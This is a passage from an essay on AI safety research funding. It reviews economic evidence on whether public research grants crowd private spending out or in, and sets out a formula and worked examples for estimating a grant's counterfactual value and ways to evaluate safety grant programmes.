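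The argument against funding is particularly weak as advice to governments. A government can fund research and pass a law in the same year, so it would be perverse to withhold the money in the hope that an accident would persuade it to legislate. Research can also make regulation easier, because lawmakers can't sensibly require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

### Subsidies to companies

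Nobody has measured c or s for AI safety, but economists have spent decades estimating c − s in other fields. This difference is the change in private research spending for each extra pound of public money. A negative number means crowding out, and a positive one means crowding in. At zero, private spending doesn't change.

David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 35 years of these studies in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* Eleven of the 33 sets of results they compared showed public money replacing private money overall.

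| What the study compared | Results showing net crowding out | All results |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firms or parts of firms, United States only | 7 | 12 |
| Firms or parts of firms, other countries | 2 | 7 |
| Industries or whole economies, United States only | 2 | 9 |
| Industries or whole economies, other countries | 0 | 5 |

Studies comparing firms often find crowding out, but those comparing industries or countries almost never do. One possible reason is spillovers to other firms, which a comparison of individual firms would miss. Another is that a scientific breakthrough can lead governments and companies to spend more on the same industry at the same time, even if neither affects the other. David and his co-authors could not tell how much each explanation contributed and declined to draw a general conclusion from such different studies.

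Subsidies sometimes fail because they pay for research that firms would have done anyway. A firm can rank its projects by expected return and fund them in order until the next one would not cover its cost of capital. A subsidy for a project above that cutoff mostly saves the firm money, so agencies are supposed to choose projects below it, where a subsidy adds research. But agencies also want successes to show to politicians, and the projects most likely to succeed are often those that firms would have funded themselves. Safety programmes can make the same mistake if reviewers give high marks for feasibility and never ask about company plans.

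Most of the American studies in the review concerned government contracts with manufacturers, many of them for defence. A manufacturer might do research under one of these contracts partly to win the order for the finished product, such as an aircraft. Few AI safety grants offer a comparable prospect of later sales.

Later studies found less crowding out. *Public R&D policies and Private R&D investment* (2014), a survey of the literature, reports that early studies found subsidies often crowded out private research, while later ones found they typically stimulate it. Dimos and Pugh's 2016 meta-analysis of 52 studies of subsidies to firms rejected crowding out but found no substantial increase in private research either.

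Here, "no substantial additionality" means that firms added little of their own money to the subsidy, not that the subsidy achieved nothing. *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, a follow-up by Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022), estimated that an extra dollar of public support led firms to spend about 7.5 cents more of their own. On that estimate, a £1 million subsidy raises total research spending by £1.075 million.

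The follow-up drew on 347 estimates of the effect of subsidies, from 25 studies. Only 29 of them, or 8.4%, showed statistically significant crowding out. A simple average of published results could be too favourable, because researchers and journals often prefer clear positive findings. Dimos and colleagues therefore converted the estimates to a common scale and fitted an equation of this form:

reported effect = a + b × standard error + random variation

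The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. If researchers publish imprecise estimates only when they are large, b will be positive. The value of a is the effect we would expect a perfectly precise study to find. This corrects for missing studies, but not for flaws in a method that most of the published studies share.

Subsidies worked better for manufacturers than for other firms, but they did not work better for high-tech firms, which AI companies resemble more closely. Most studies compared subsidised firms with unsubsidised ones that seemed similar, but the subsidised firms may have had better projects to begin with, in which case they would have spent more even without subsidies.

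Bajgar and Srholec (2025) dealt with this problem in *Crowding in or crowding out?* by using reviewers' scores of applications. They studied ALFA, a Czech programme worth about €340 million that held four calls for proposals between 2010 and 2013. Projects just above the funding cut-off were probably much like those just below it, so later differences between the two groups of firms are good evidence of what the subsidy did. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

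In firms with fewer than 250 employees, each unit of subsidy raised research spending by about 2.3 units, including the subsidy itself and about 1.3 units from elsewhere. The increase continued after the projects ended, possibly because the same agency gave the firms further subsidies. Large firms did not increase their research spending, and public money replaced some of their own.

An earlier version of the study, *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?* (2023), suggests three reasons for the difference. Small firms find it harder to borrow, and winning a competition helps them more with outside investors. Large firms have many projects under way, so they can apply with one they intend to do anyway.

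A leading AI company is like the large Czech firms in this respect, so a government subsidy for its safety team would probably replace much of the company's own spending. A start-up that sells testing tools is more like the small firms, although AI start-ups may find it easier to raise money than a typical Czech manufacturer. The last of the three reasons can also apply to universities. A famous laboratory with twenty safety projects can propose one it has already begun, but a young researcher with a single idea may have to abandon it if the application fails.

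The Czech study also shows that increased spending is weak evidence of better results. Bajgar and Srholec found no positive effect on patents, employment, or longer-term sales and productivity in the small firms. The subsidies were so small relative to the firms that the extra research would have needed annual returns of hundreds of percent to make a visible difference. Evaluators of safety grants can expect the same difficulty, since even a valuable £500,000 project is unlikely to produce a measurable fall in accidents.

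Evidence from defence spending gives more support to crowding in, where public funding leads companies to spend more. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, compared industries across the OECD's mostly rich member countries and used data on French firms. They used predicted changes in defence research spending to find changes in public funding that did not simply follow promising technology. A government may increase its defence budget because of a foreign threat, whatever the prospects of its chemical industry.

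*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* found that 10% more government-funded research in an industry or firm led to 5–6% more privately funded research there. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries. This suggests that some of the benefit of a British safety grant could be extra research spending by American companies, which an evaluation limited to Britain would miss.

These percentages can't be applied directly to AI, because private spending there is so much larger than public spending. A 10% increase in the roughly $3.3 billion of American public money for AI research would be $330 million. Private AI investment was $285.9 billion in 2025, and a 5% increase would be about $14.3 billion. Each extra public dollar would have to attract about $43 of private money, which is hardly credible. Private investment also includes far more than research. The study is good evidence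 that public money can increase private research spending, but it can't be used to estimate how much private money a safety grant would attract.

In a British government report, *To what extent does public R&D leverage private capital investment?*, Velez Ospina (2025) used data from 35 OECD countries to study whether public research also attracts private investment in buildings, machinery and software. A 1% rise in British public research was associated with 0.15–0.20% more of this investment in the same year. The total increase reached 0.58–0.68% over 10 to 16 years, mainly because high investment in one year carries over into the next in the model.

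This is much weaker evidence than the Czech or defence studies. Velez Ospina, who describes the study as exploratory, found, surprisingly, that foreign public research had about as much effect on British investment as Britain's own. Ideas crossing borders could explain this, but so could a worldwide boom that raised both public research and private investment. AI is going through such a boom, so companies may spend more on safety in the years when governments do, even if neither influences the other.

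### Grants to universities

Most of the safety programmes described so far fund universities and nonprofits, so companies can't use the grants to pay for projects they were already planning. Companies respond to what the grants produce, such as papers, trained people and usable inventions.

Summaries of this evidence are usually positive. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, reports that most studies find $0.10 to $0.30 of extra private research for each public dollar spent in universities or government laboratories, and $0.32 for research supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). ITIF was trying to debunk the idea that federal research crowds out private research, so its selection of studies may be favourable. Even so, its figures imply a modest response, since at $0.20 per dollar, £10 million of grants would lead companies to spend an extra £2 million.

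In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied university papers, doctoral dissertations and patents separately. They measured how closely each matched the work of publicly traded American companies from 1980 to 2015. To find changes in university research that new technological opportunities had not caused, they used shifts in federal research budgets that were predictable from the politics of congressional committees.

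The table shows the change in a company's research after an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much something typically varies.

| What increased | Company patents | Company papers | Scientists employed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| Relevant doctoral dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Relevant university papers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

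Companies did less research in response to university inventions and more in response to the supply of people trained at universities. The published version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation* (2026), reaches similar conclusions about patents and doctoral graduates. It also finds that university papers do more to encourage company research in the life sciences and among firms near the technological frontier.

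If safety research works the same way, a finished defence that companies can install would replace more of their work than a theoretical paper would. Training doctoral students would be more likely to increase the work companies do, because they could hire the graduates. But part of the effect of university patents probably comes from start-ups that use them to compete with established companies. A free safety method doesn't create a competitor in the same way, so the 51% fall is probably a poor guide to its effect.

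The small response to papers is evidence against strong crowding out, but companies may be continuing their own research because they haven't read the university's or can't use it. In that case the grant adds to total spending without making any product safer. Leading AI companies may be more likely than most to read and use university research, since they work near the frontier and do a lot of research of their own. Arora and colleagues mention AI as an exception to the general withdrawal of large companies from basic research. Companies' share of papers at a major machine-learning conference rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016.

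History also suggests that companies sometimes do research because universities don't. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (2025), by a team that includes Arora and Belenzon, found that large firms near the technological frontier were likely to invest in science, especially in disciplines where American universities lagged behind. AI companies are in a similar position today, because few universities can afford to train the largest models. If governments gave universities enough computing power to catch up, companies might eventually do less of this research. Society could still gain, because universities can study problems that a company would rather not publicise.

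The most detailed evidence on university grants comes from medicine. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) estimated how 153,076 NIH grants from 1980 to 2005 affected patents held by drug and biotechnology companies. They divided medical research into areas that each paired a disease with a scientific approach, such as cancer with cell signalling.

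NIH committees rank the applications within each scientific field. Each NIH institute, which usually covers one type of disease, then funds the applications assigned to it in order of rank until its money runs out. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off. If a research area had ten applications in that range, they expected five to succeed. If seven did, the area had received two extra grants, largely by chance. They controlled for the reviewers' scores and checked whether companies produced more patents in areas that received more of this extra money.

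"Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting" estimates that an extra $10 million in US National Institutes of Health funding produced 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. About half of those patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. Evaluating safety grants only by their intended results could similarly miss much of their value.

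To allow for crowding out, Azoulay and colleagues counted all company patents in related areas, including those that did not cite NIH-funded research. The total rose by 2.7, slightly more than the 2.3 extra patents that cited the funded research directly. Complete crowding out is therefore unlikely, since the total would not have risen if companies had abandoned as many patents as public research produced. But companies might have spent less and still produced more patents because public research made their own work more efficient.

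The estimate of 2.7 patents is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about five patents. A comparison using all changes in funding, including those not due to chance, gave a more precise estimate of 3.2, but it is more open to the objection that NIH and companies were both following promising science.

How far this applies to AI safety depends on whether companies can sell what they develop from the public results. A drug company can patent a treatment based on a university's discovery, which gives it a strong reason to spend. A way to find security flaws in AI agents might also lead companies to spend, because customers will pay for secure agents. A proof that a certain kind of AI would accept being switched off is much less likely to lead to a product. Crowding in is therefore most likely on problems that companies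 already care about, but public money also replaces the most private work there, so c and s tend to be high together. When both are close to zero, companies ignore the research and each pound of grant adds about a pound of work.

Companies can also take years to respond to public funding. A study by Andrew Toole, included in the review by David and colleagues, found that a 1% increase in the stock of public basic medical research raised drug companies' research by about half a percent, but only after six to eight years. The delay should be shorter in AI, where researchers can usually test an idea much faster than a drug company can. Even so, a year after a grant may be too soon to tell whether it has led companies to spend more, especially if the grant pays for theory or doctoral training.

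### When researchers are scarce

Public money can also raise the pay of researchers whom companies want to hire. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) points out that most research spending goes on salaries. The number of qualified scientists responds slowly to pay because training takes years, so part of any extra public money goes to higher pay for the same people.

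Using American survey data, Goolsbee found that government research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, particularly physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. Conventional estimates of how much research policy achieves might therefore be 30–50% too high. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about a plan to give universities more research money, notes that mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. It predicts that the plan would raise pay for professors and their research teams.

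Suppose only 100 people can do a certain kind of safety research. Companies employ 50 of them and universities the other 50, and each researcher costs £200,000 a year. The government gives the universities another £5 million a year to hire more. If companies keep their budget at £10 million, competition raises the cost of each researcher to £250,000. Universities now employ 60 people and companies 40. Company spending hasn't changed, so a survey of spending would show no crowding out, but companies are doing a fifth less of this research.

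If the companies refuse to lose anyone, the cost per researcher rises to £300,000 and their spending rises from £10 million to £15 million. The same 100 people would be doing the same amount of research, but an evaluator who counted only money would conclude that each public pound had led companies to spend another pound.

David and colleagues warn that if public spending raises the price of research, studies of whole economies overstate how much research companies add in response, so some of the evidence on crowding in looks too favourable. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by counting patents, since higher pay alone doesn't increase the number of patents. An evaluator of safety grants could count researchers as well as money, and check where new staff worked before.

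Moving a researcher from a company to a university can still be worthwhile, because they may publish more and choose problems that the company neglected. The benefit is the difference in value between their work in the two jobs, which is usually smaller than the full value of the new work.

The shortage matters less if a grant brings in people from outside the field, as the Alignment Project probably does by funding economists and mathematicians. If another £5 million attracted 25 such people at £200,000 each and they were as productive as the existing researchers, research would rise by a quarter without raising anyone's pay. Newcomers would probably need time to learn the subject, so the increase would be smaller at first.

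Doctoral training also increases the supply of researchers, but slowly. Companies may hire many of the graduates, so the resulting increase in research could appear mainly at companies. An evaluation of universities alone would miss that increase and might even count the graduates' departure as a loss.

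## How can the counterfactual value of a public grant be estimated?

A government choosing between safety grants needs to know how much good each project would do and how much of that good would have happened anyway. One formula combines the two:

V = G[(1 − r)v + rw] + A

- V is the counterfactual value of the grant.
- G is the size of the grant.
- r is the replacement share.
- v is the value of each pound of the funded work.
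- w is the value of each pound of whatever others do with the money they no longer need to spend on that work.
- A is the value of getting the replaced part of the work sooner.

With the grant, the project produces work worth Gv. The companies or donors who would have paid for part of it can spend rG on something else, which is worth rGw. Without the grant, they would have spent that rG on the project and produced work worth rGv. Subtracting rGv from Gv + rGw leaves G[(1 − r)v + rw], and A then allows for the difference in timing.

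The formula values the replaced and additional parts of a project equally per pound, which is often wrong. If a company would have done the part that sells, the additional part may protect outsiders, or it may be work that nobody needed. The formula also assumes that others would have paid the same price. A company that already owns the chips and models might do £800,000 worth of university work for £400,000, so the grant would free only half as much money. If the company carries on with its own version regardless, the grant frees nothing and w is zero.

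Both r and A depend on the period the evaluator chooses. If a university finishes a method three years before a company would have, a short period gives an r of 0, and the method's full value is attributed to the grant. An evaluator who then added three years of earlier use as A would count the same benefit twice. It is safer to choose a long period for r and account for timing in A.

### A worked example

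All the numbers in this example are invented. A government can give £1 million either to a robustness project or to a project in evaluation science, which studies how to test AI systems reliably. The replacement share is 0.8 for the robustness project and 0.1 for the evaluation science project. Each pound's worth of evaluation science counts as one point.

If w and A are both zero, the evaluation grant is worth 900,000 points. The robustness grant pays for only £200,000 of additional work, so each pound of that work would have to be worth 4.5 points to match the evaluation grant.

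If companies spend the money they save on something worth 0.3 points per pound, the £100,000 freed by the evaluation grant raises that grant's value to 930,000 points. The robustness grant frees £800,000, which produces 240,000 points, so its additional work has to supply the other 690,000 to match the evaluation grant. Robustness work now needs to be only 3.45 times as valuable per pound as evaluation work.

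The table changes one assumption at a time from the case where w and A are zero. In the timing rows, each year of earlier use adds a tenth of the replaced work's full value.

| Assumption | How many times as valuable robustness work must be |
|---|---:|
| Starting case | 4.5 |
| r for robustness is 0.5 instead of 0.8 | 1.8 |
| r for robustness is 0.9 instead of 0.8 | 9.0 |
| r for evaluation is 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 3.5 |
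| Freed money is worth 0.3 points per pound | 3.45 |
| Freed money does harm worth 0.3 points per pound | 5.55 |
| Both grants bring the replaced work forward by one year | 3.25 |
| Both grants bring the replaced work forward by three years | 2.11 |

An error in r matters far more when r is high. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the additional work and doubles the required multiple. Raising the evaluation grant's r from 0.1 to 0.2 only reduces the multiple from 4.5 to 4. A funder with little time for research should therefore focus on the projects that companies seem likely to do, because a rough guess of r is good enough for the others.

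Timing can change which grant is worth more. Suppose robustness work is worth three points per pound and freed money is worth 0.3. Ignoring timing, the robustness grant is worth 840,000 points and the evaluation grant 930,000. But the replaced part of the robustness project is worth 2.4 million points, and getting it a year sooner adds a tenth of that, or 240,000. The same speed-up adds only 10,000 to the evaluation grant. If both grants speed up the replaced work by more than about five months, the robustness grant is worth more.

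A tenth per year is a convenient assumption, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. A defence that arrives a year early may be worth nearly its full value for that year if a major attack follows, and almost nothing if the period is quiet. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger from later systems, so early work is useful for longer. Shifting computing from customers to safety work early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These reductions come from extra safety work as well as better timing, and the model is about a company's own computing, so they can't supply a value for A, but they are a reason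 not to set it at zero.

If r is unrelated to the value of the work, an evaluator can use the average of r. A grant has the same expected value if r is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1 as it does if r is certain to be 0.8. But companies are more likely to copy or pursue research that turns out well. For example, a robustness idea might have an even chance of success. If it succeeds, it is worth six points per pound, but every company would have found it too, so r is 1. If it fails, it is worth nothing and r is 0.6. Multiplying the averages gives 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 points per pound, yet the grant adds nothing in either case (leaving aside w and A). An evaluator should therefore estimate r for the case in which the project succeeds, because r makes no difference when the work is worth nothing.

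### What happens to the freed money

Most discussions of replacement cover only r and leave out what happens to the money that a grant frees. GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, has estimated w for years. It calls displacing other funders "funging" and attracting them "leverage".

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains the method with an imaginary pill. A charity spends $5,000 distributing the pill, which leads a government to spend $5,000 too, and together they save 1,000 lives. If everyone's money counts equally, each life costs $10. But the government would otherwise have used its $5,000 to save 250 lives. GiveWell subtracts those 250 lives and credits the charity with saving 750 for its own $5,000, or $6.66 per life.

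The formula gives the same answer if r is −1, meaning that each dollar from the charity attracts another dollar instead of replacing one. The pill saves 0.1 lives per dollar and the government's alternative saves 0.05, so V = 5,000 × (2 × 0.1 − 0.05) = 750. A negative r therefore accounts for crowding in. Funders who claim to "unlock" private money usually omit the subtraction of 0.05, which is the good the attracted money would have done elsewhere. If a safety grant leads a company to move £1 million from its interpretability team to better monitoring, the gain from that £1 million is the value of the monitoring minus the value of the lost interpretability work.

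For real programmes, GiveWell estimates the probability that another funder would step in and multiplies it by the value of that funder's other spending. One programme gives children preventive malaria drugs during the rainy season. GiveWell estimates that governments' other spending is about 5% as valuable as the drugs, and that the other spending of the Global Fund, a large international health funder, is about 14% as valuable. In Togo, it rates the programme at about 11 times the value of giving people cash, and in Sokoto, Nigeria, at about 30 times. An important reason for the gap is that another funder is more likely to pay in Togo.

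Because w is so low, the result depends almost entirely on r. If a grant had an even chance of displacing government spending, it would keep 52.5% of its value, or 57% if the displaced spending were the Global Fund's. GiveWell puts these alternative uses in a separate worksheet, so a critic can dispute the 5% without disputing the rest of the calculation. A government research agency could easily do the same.

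For AI safety, w depends on whom the grant displaces. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has modelled displacement among funders who all want to do as much good as possible and agree on how cost-effective each opportunity is. Displaced money would then go to the next project on their shared list, so w would be only slightly below v. METR's donors may be a little like these funders. If a government paid for a METR project that they had planned to fund, they would probably give the money to other safety work, so a high r would weaken the case for the grant less.

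When a public project makes a company's own safety project unnecessary, managers may move the researchers to another safety problem, to a new product feature or to making models more capable. Moving them to capabilities work could have negative value if faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. An evaluator can ask companies what the staff of earlier safety projects did next, which is better evidence than companies' predictions about future moves.

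Estimates need particular care when a government and a company fund a project jointly. GiveWell (2011) warned that the more leverage a funder claims, the more likely it is that another funder is leveraging it instead. Suppose a government puts £1 million into a project and a company puts in £5 million. The government may claim that each public pound attracted five private ones, when the company had already planned the project and the grant simply covered a sixth of its cost. GiveWell guessed that a funder's true impact is higher when its partner gives well under a dollar for each dollar, because the partner may then be contributing only for the sake of the match. OpenAI's contribution, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, is well under that level, but the rule is a guess about motives, so an evaluator would still need to ask what OpenAI would otherwise have funded.

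### Estimating the replacement share before a grant

No single source is enough to determine r in advance, but several provide partial evidence. A funder learns more by combining them because their errors often run in opposite directions.

Company publications are the easiest evidence to collect. If three companies have published on a problem in the past year, people at those companies are working on it. The main weakness of this evidence is that a company can do a lot of work without publishing any of it, as with content filters. A lack of papers is therefore weak evidence of a low r, especially where a result would help competitors. Papers also appear months or years after the decision to start the work, so they reflect old priorities.

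Job adverts give earlier evidence of a company's plans, since a company usually advertises before a team starts work. Five adverts for engineers to build secure environments for agents suggest that a university project on the same subject will soon have competition. But the company may fill the posts late or never. Adverts are also too vague to show what the work will be, since a "safety researcher" could study deception or tune a filter. And a company may give a safety problem to existing staff without advertising.

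A funder can also ask companies in confidence what they plan, as the agencies behind AI Forge could. The most useful answers are specific, such as how many people will work on a problem and whether the company will publish the results. A company that wants to look responsible may exaggerate its plans, as OpenAI's unmet promise of 20% of its computing shows, while one that wants research done at public expense may claim to have no plans. Confidentiality reduces only the temptation to exaggerate. A funder that asks every year can compare past answers with what companies did and discount new answers accordingly.

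Forecasters can combine these clues. Their question should be precise enough to settle later, such as "By the end of 2029, will a leading company use a method that blocks 99% of the attacks in this test?" They should assume that the government does not make the grant. Otherwise, they may include progress that the grant would cause and overestimate r.

The same forecast can be used to estimate A, the value of having the result earlier. Suppose a university with a grant would solve a problem in one year. Forecasters put the chance that industry would have solved it without the grant at 10% by the end of the first year, 40% by the second, 60% by the third, 70% by the fourth and 80% by the fifth. The five-year replacement share, r, is therefore 0.8. There is a 30% chance that the university is one year ahead of industry, 20% that it is two years ahead, 10% that it is three and 10% that it is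 four, which gives an average of 1.4 years of earlier use. If each year of earlier use is worth a tenth of the work's full value, A is 14% of that value. This is on top of the 20% that is additional, so an estimate based only on r would leave out about two-fifths of the total benefit.

Forecasts of AI progress have been unreliable, though. A forecast made a year before ARIA cancelled its £18 million award would probably have put r too low, because AI then progressed faster than expected. Forecasters who correctly predict when industry will solve a problem can still be wrong to assume that anyone outside will benefit, because a company may keep the solution to itself.

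#### Does safety simply follow capability?

Scores on a safety test sometimes improve without anyone working on the problem it measures. A larger model that knows more facts will tend to make fewer factual errors, even if its developer gave no thought to honesty. A grant that raised scores on a test of factual accuracy would then replace progress that was coming anyway.

*Safetywashing* (2024) tested how common this is by measuring whether dozens of chat models' scores on widely used safety benchmarks, or standard tests, rose with the models' general capabilities and the computing used to train them. Scores on many of the benchmarks closely tracked both. The title refers to the risk that a developer presents an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. The paper instead favours differential progress, meaning technical improvements that raise a model's safety disproportionately compared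 with its other attributes.

A funder can run the same kind of check on a safety benchmark where a grant applicant proposes to improve scores. For perhaps 30 existing models, the funder would combine results on general tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge into one capability score, and see how well it predicts the safety score. The funder could then use the expected rise in capability to forecast the safety score of a model two years from now, and count only improvement beyond that forecast as additional. ARIA asked its applicants for a similar prediction.

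The check is much better at identifying high replacement shares than low ones. *Safetywashing* cautions that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A low correlation also doesn't show that companies ignore the problem. For example, models' resistance to malicious instructions might be unrelated to their general ability because it depends on how much effort each developer puts into defences. The correlation would then be close to zero, even if every developer had a large team working on the problem. For such a problem, the funder has to go back to papers, adverts and plans.

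A high correlation can also mislead. Newer models are usually more capable and have had more safety training. If the safety training caused the improvement, the scores would still rise together, but progress would stop if companies cut that training, so the replacement share would be high only while they kept paying for it. Comparing models of similar ability that had different amounts of safety training would help separate the effects of ability and training, but companies seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to do this.

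The study's models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and a relationship found among 2024 chat models may not hold for agents that work unsupervised for days. The method remains more useful than the individual results because anyone with access to current models can repeat it.

### Estimating it afterwards

Once a programme has run for a few years, an evaluator can look for evidence of what would have happened without it. One way is to compare projects just above and just below the funding line, as the studies of Czech firms and American medical research did.

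The result applies to projects near the funding cutoff. The best proposals may differ, because a famous team with the highest score could have raised money elsewhere. A funder that generalises from projects near the cutoff might therefore overestimate how much its grants add. The design also fails if reviewers knew the cutoff and raised the scores of proposals they favoured to get them over it.

Randomising avoids that problem. Reviewers first accept the clearly excellent proposals and reject the clearly poor ones. The funder then draws lots among the rest, which reviewers can't reliably separate anyway. Because chance alone decides which of these get the money, the two groups should be alike on average in everything, including ambition and access to other funders. The weakness of this method is its small sample. With 40 winners and 40 losers, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting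 an effect of about 0.63 standard deviations, which is large for a research grant. Pooling the results of three such lotteries would lower the detectable effect to about 0.36.

Evaluators can also ask rejected applicants what they did next. Some will have found another funder, some will have done a smaller version in their spare time, and some will have dropped the idea. Their answers give a direct estimate of how many projects depended on the grant. However, applicants who dropped their project are less likely to reply to a survey, and those who hope to apply again have a reason to say that they could do nothing without the money. Evaluators can check some of the answers against university web pages, public grant databases and published papers.

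All three approaches can show whether the same team would have done the work with other funding, but not whether other people would have done it. Suppose a funded team finds a way to detect hidden instructions and a rejected team doesn't. Comparing the two makes the grant look fully additional. But if a company was about to release the same method, the replacement share was close to 1. The comparison can't reveal this, because the company's release would have benefited both teams equally.

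An evaluator can detect that kind of replacement by comparing whole subjects instead of teams. The study of American medical grants did this by looking at research areas that received more money by luck. AI safety may be too small a field for this method. A programme with 60 projects might cover 15 subjects, and a single breakthrough or accident would have a much larger effect on any one of them than the grants would.

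An evaluator can also trace how companies use a grant's results, by looking for funded methods in their papers, safety reports and open-source code. Use alone doesn't prove that the grant mattered, because a company that adopts a free method might otherwise have spent three months writing its own. The evaluator can therefore ask the engineers who adopted the method what they would have used instead, and when it would have been ready. Internal documents from before the adoption are better evidence than memories, since people tend to forget how close they were to solving a problem that someone else solved first. Tracing misses companies that use a method without disclosing it.

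### A possible study of the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 proposals that it did not fund. These had passed the same first review as the 60 it funded, so they make a much better comparison group than the roughly 700 proposals that the UK AI Security Institute rejected earlier.

The evaluator would start with the reviewers' scores. A moderation board made the final selection, so there may be no cutoff score that cleanly separates funded from unfunded projects. If the board mostly followed the scores, the study could concentrate on about 20 projects on each side of the cutoff. If the board often overruled the scores, for example to balance subjects, the evaluator would have to compare all 101 projects and adjust for the scores, the field and the team's earlier record. This comparison would be less convincing, because the board may have noticed merits that the scores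 didn't reflect.

Before looking at any results, the evaluator would write down what to measure and when:

- After one year, whether each team has started the proposed work, with whose money, and how many researchers are working on it.
- After two or three years, what the team has produced, with ratings from specialists who don't know which projects received grants.
- After five years, whether companies use the results and what they would have used otherwise.

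The share of funded projects that would have gone ahead without the grant is the easiest of these to measure. If all 60 funded projects go ahead and so do 16 of the 41 unfunded ones, the estimated share is about 39%, with a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. That is imprecise, but it would rule out both that nearly all the projects depended on the fund and that hardly any did.

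The 39% estimate covers only replacement by the same team. Suppose the specialists also judge that, for projects that would not have gone ahead without the grant, companies would have done a fifth of the work within five years. The combined replacement share is then 39% plus a fifth of the remaining 61%, or about 51%. Keeping the two parts separate is useful because they have different values of w. For the 39%, the grant mostly frees money for charities and other research funders, who may spend it on more safety work, while for the other 12% it frees money for companies.

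Later outcomes are much harder to study with so few projects. Even with all 101, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the specialists' ratings only if the difference was at least 0.57 standard deviations. With 20 projects on each side of the line, it would have to be about 0.89. Adoption by companies is harder to study because it is rare. If companies adopted the work from 10% of funded projects and 5% of the others, the expected counts would be six and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study of this size could provide some evidence about whether the grants caused work to happen, but very little about whether that work made AI safer.

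An institute that waited five years for the slow outcomes would have to design several more funding rounds without those results. By the time they arrived, companies' interests might have changed so much that the results no longer applied.

Some features of the programme would distort the comparison. If the institute's help with applicants' plans enabled some of the 41 to win money elsewhere, the programme caused those projects too, and the comparison would understate its effect. An unfunded team may also build on a funded team's published results, which narrows the gap between them because the grant helped both. But a philosopher who almost won a grant may be discouraged and leave the subject, which would make the comparison overstate the programme's effect.

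The institute could make the next evaluation much easier at little cost by asking each applicant to name other possible funders, collecting forecasts of when industry will solve each problem, and drawing lots among proposals that reviewers rate about equally. It has to do all of this before it announces the awards, because nobody can reconstruct honest expectations afterwards.

### Asking how much a programme would have to achieve

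For a very large programme, even a rough estimate of v may not be possible. RAND, an American research organisation, instead used break-even analysis in its study of a major national research programme on AI trustworthiness. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a public discussion page on the study, the analysis examines whether plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs could justify the investment.

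A break-even analysis calculates the least a programme would have to achieve to be worth its cost, not what it will achieve. If a programme costs C and would reduce the probability of a loss L, it breaks even when the reduction equals C ÷ L. This assumes all the work is additional. If others would have done a share r of it, the work has to reduce the probability by C ÷ [(1 − r)L], leaving aside w and A.

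The table applies this to an imaginary $10 billion programme. The last row uses a population of 340 million and a value of $10 million per American life, the figure Jones gives for American policymakers in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

| Loss the programme might prevent | Required reduction in probability if r = 0 | If r = 0.5 | If r = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points | 20 | 50 |
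| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point | 2 | 5 |
| The death of everyone in the United States | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.0006 | 0.0015 |

For ordinary accidents, the replacement share can decide whether a programme is worth funding. If companies would do 80% of the work anyway, the programme must reduce the risk by five times as much to justify its cost. It might plausibly cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by ten percentage points, but hardly by 50. For extinction, the required reduction is so small that even after multiplying it by five, someone who thinks the danger is real and the research has some chance of helping could still favour the programme.

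However, a low threshold is not evidence that a programme will reach it. Nobody can observe a fall of 0.0003 percentage points in the risk of extinction, so the result depends on a judgement about whether the research would help at all. Almost any safety programme would pass the same test if it had a slight chance of preventing extinction. Break-even analysis can support spending $10 billion, but a government can't use it to choose between robustness and evaluation science, because that choice requires an estimate of r for each.

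Jones estimates how much society as a whole should spend. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of output every year, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the scenarios in Jones's model, spending at least 1% of output a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

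One per cent of American output is about $300 billion, some 90 times the roughly $3.3 billion that the federal government spends on all non-defence AI research. But Jones's figure covers both public and private spending. To set a public budget from it, a government would have to subtract only what companies and donors would still spend on reducing the same risks once the public money arrived, since they might withdraw some of their own.

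## Is public money always worth most where industry spends least?

Companies spend heavily on robustness and very little on agent foundations, so a government that wants its money to add something might fund the areas where companies spend least. The usual argument for doing so is that returns diminish, because the first money in an area pays for the easiest work and later money buys less.

Suppose the work in an area is worth k ln(x), where x is the total spent on the area, ln is the natural logarithm, and k reflects how important the area is and how readily money turns into progress. Every doubling of x adds the same value, about 0.69k. The next pound is worth the slope of the curve, k/x. This is why, as described earlier, the next pound is worth a hundred times as much in an area with £10 million as in an equally important one with £1 billion.

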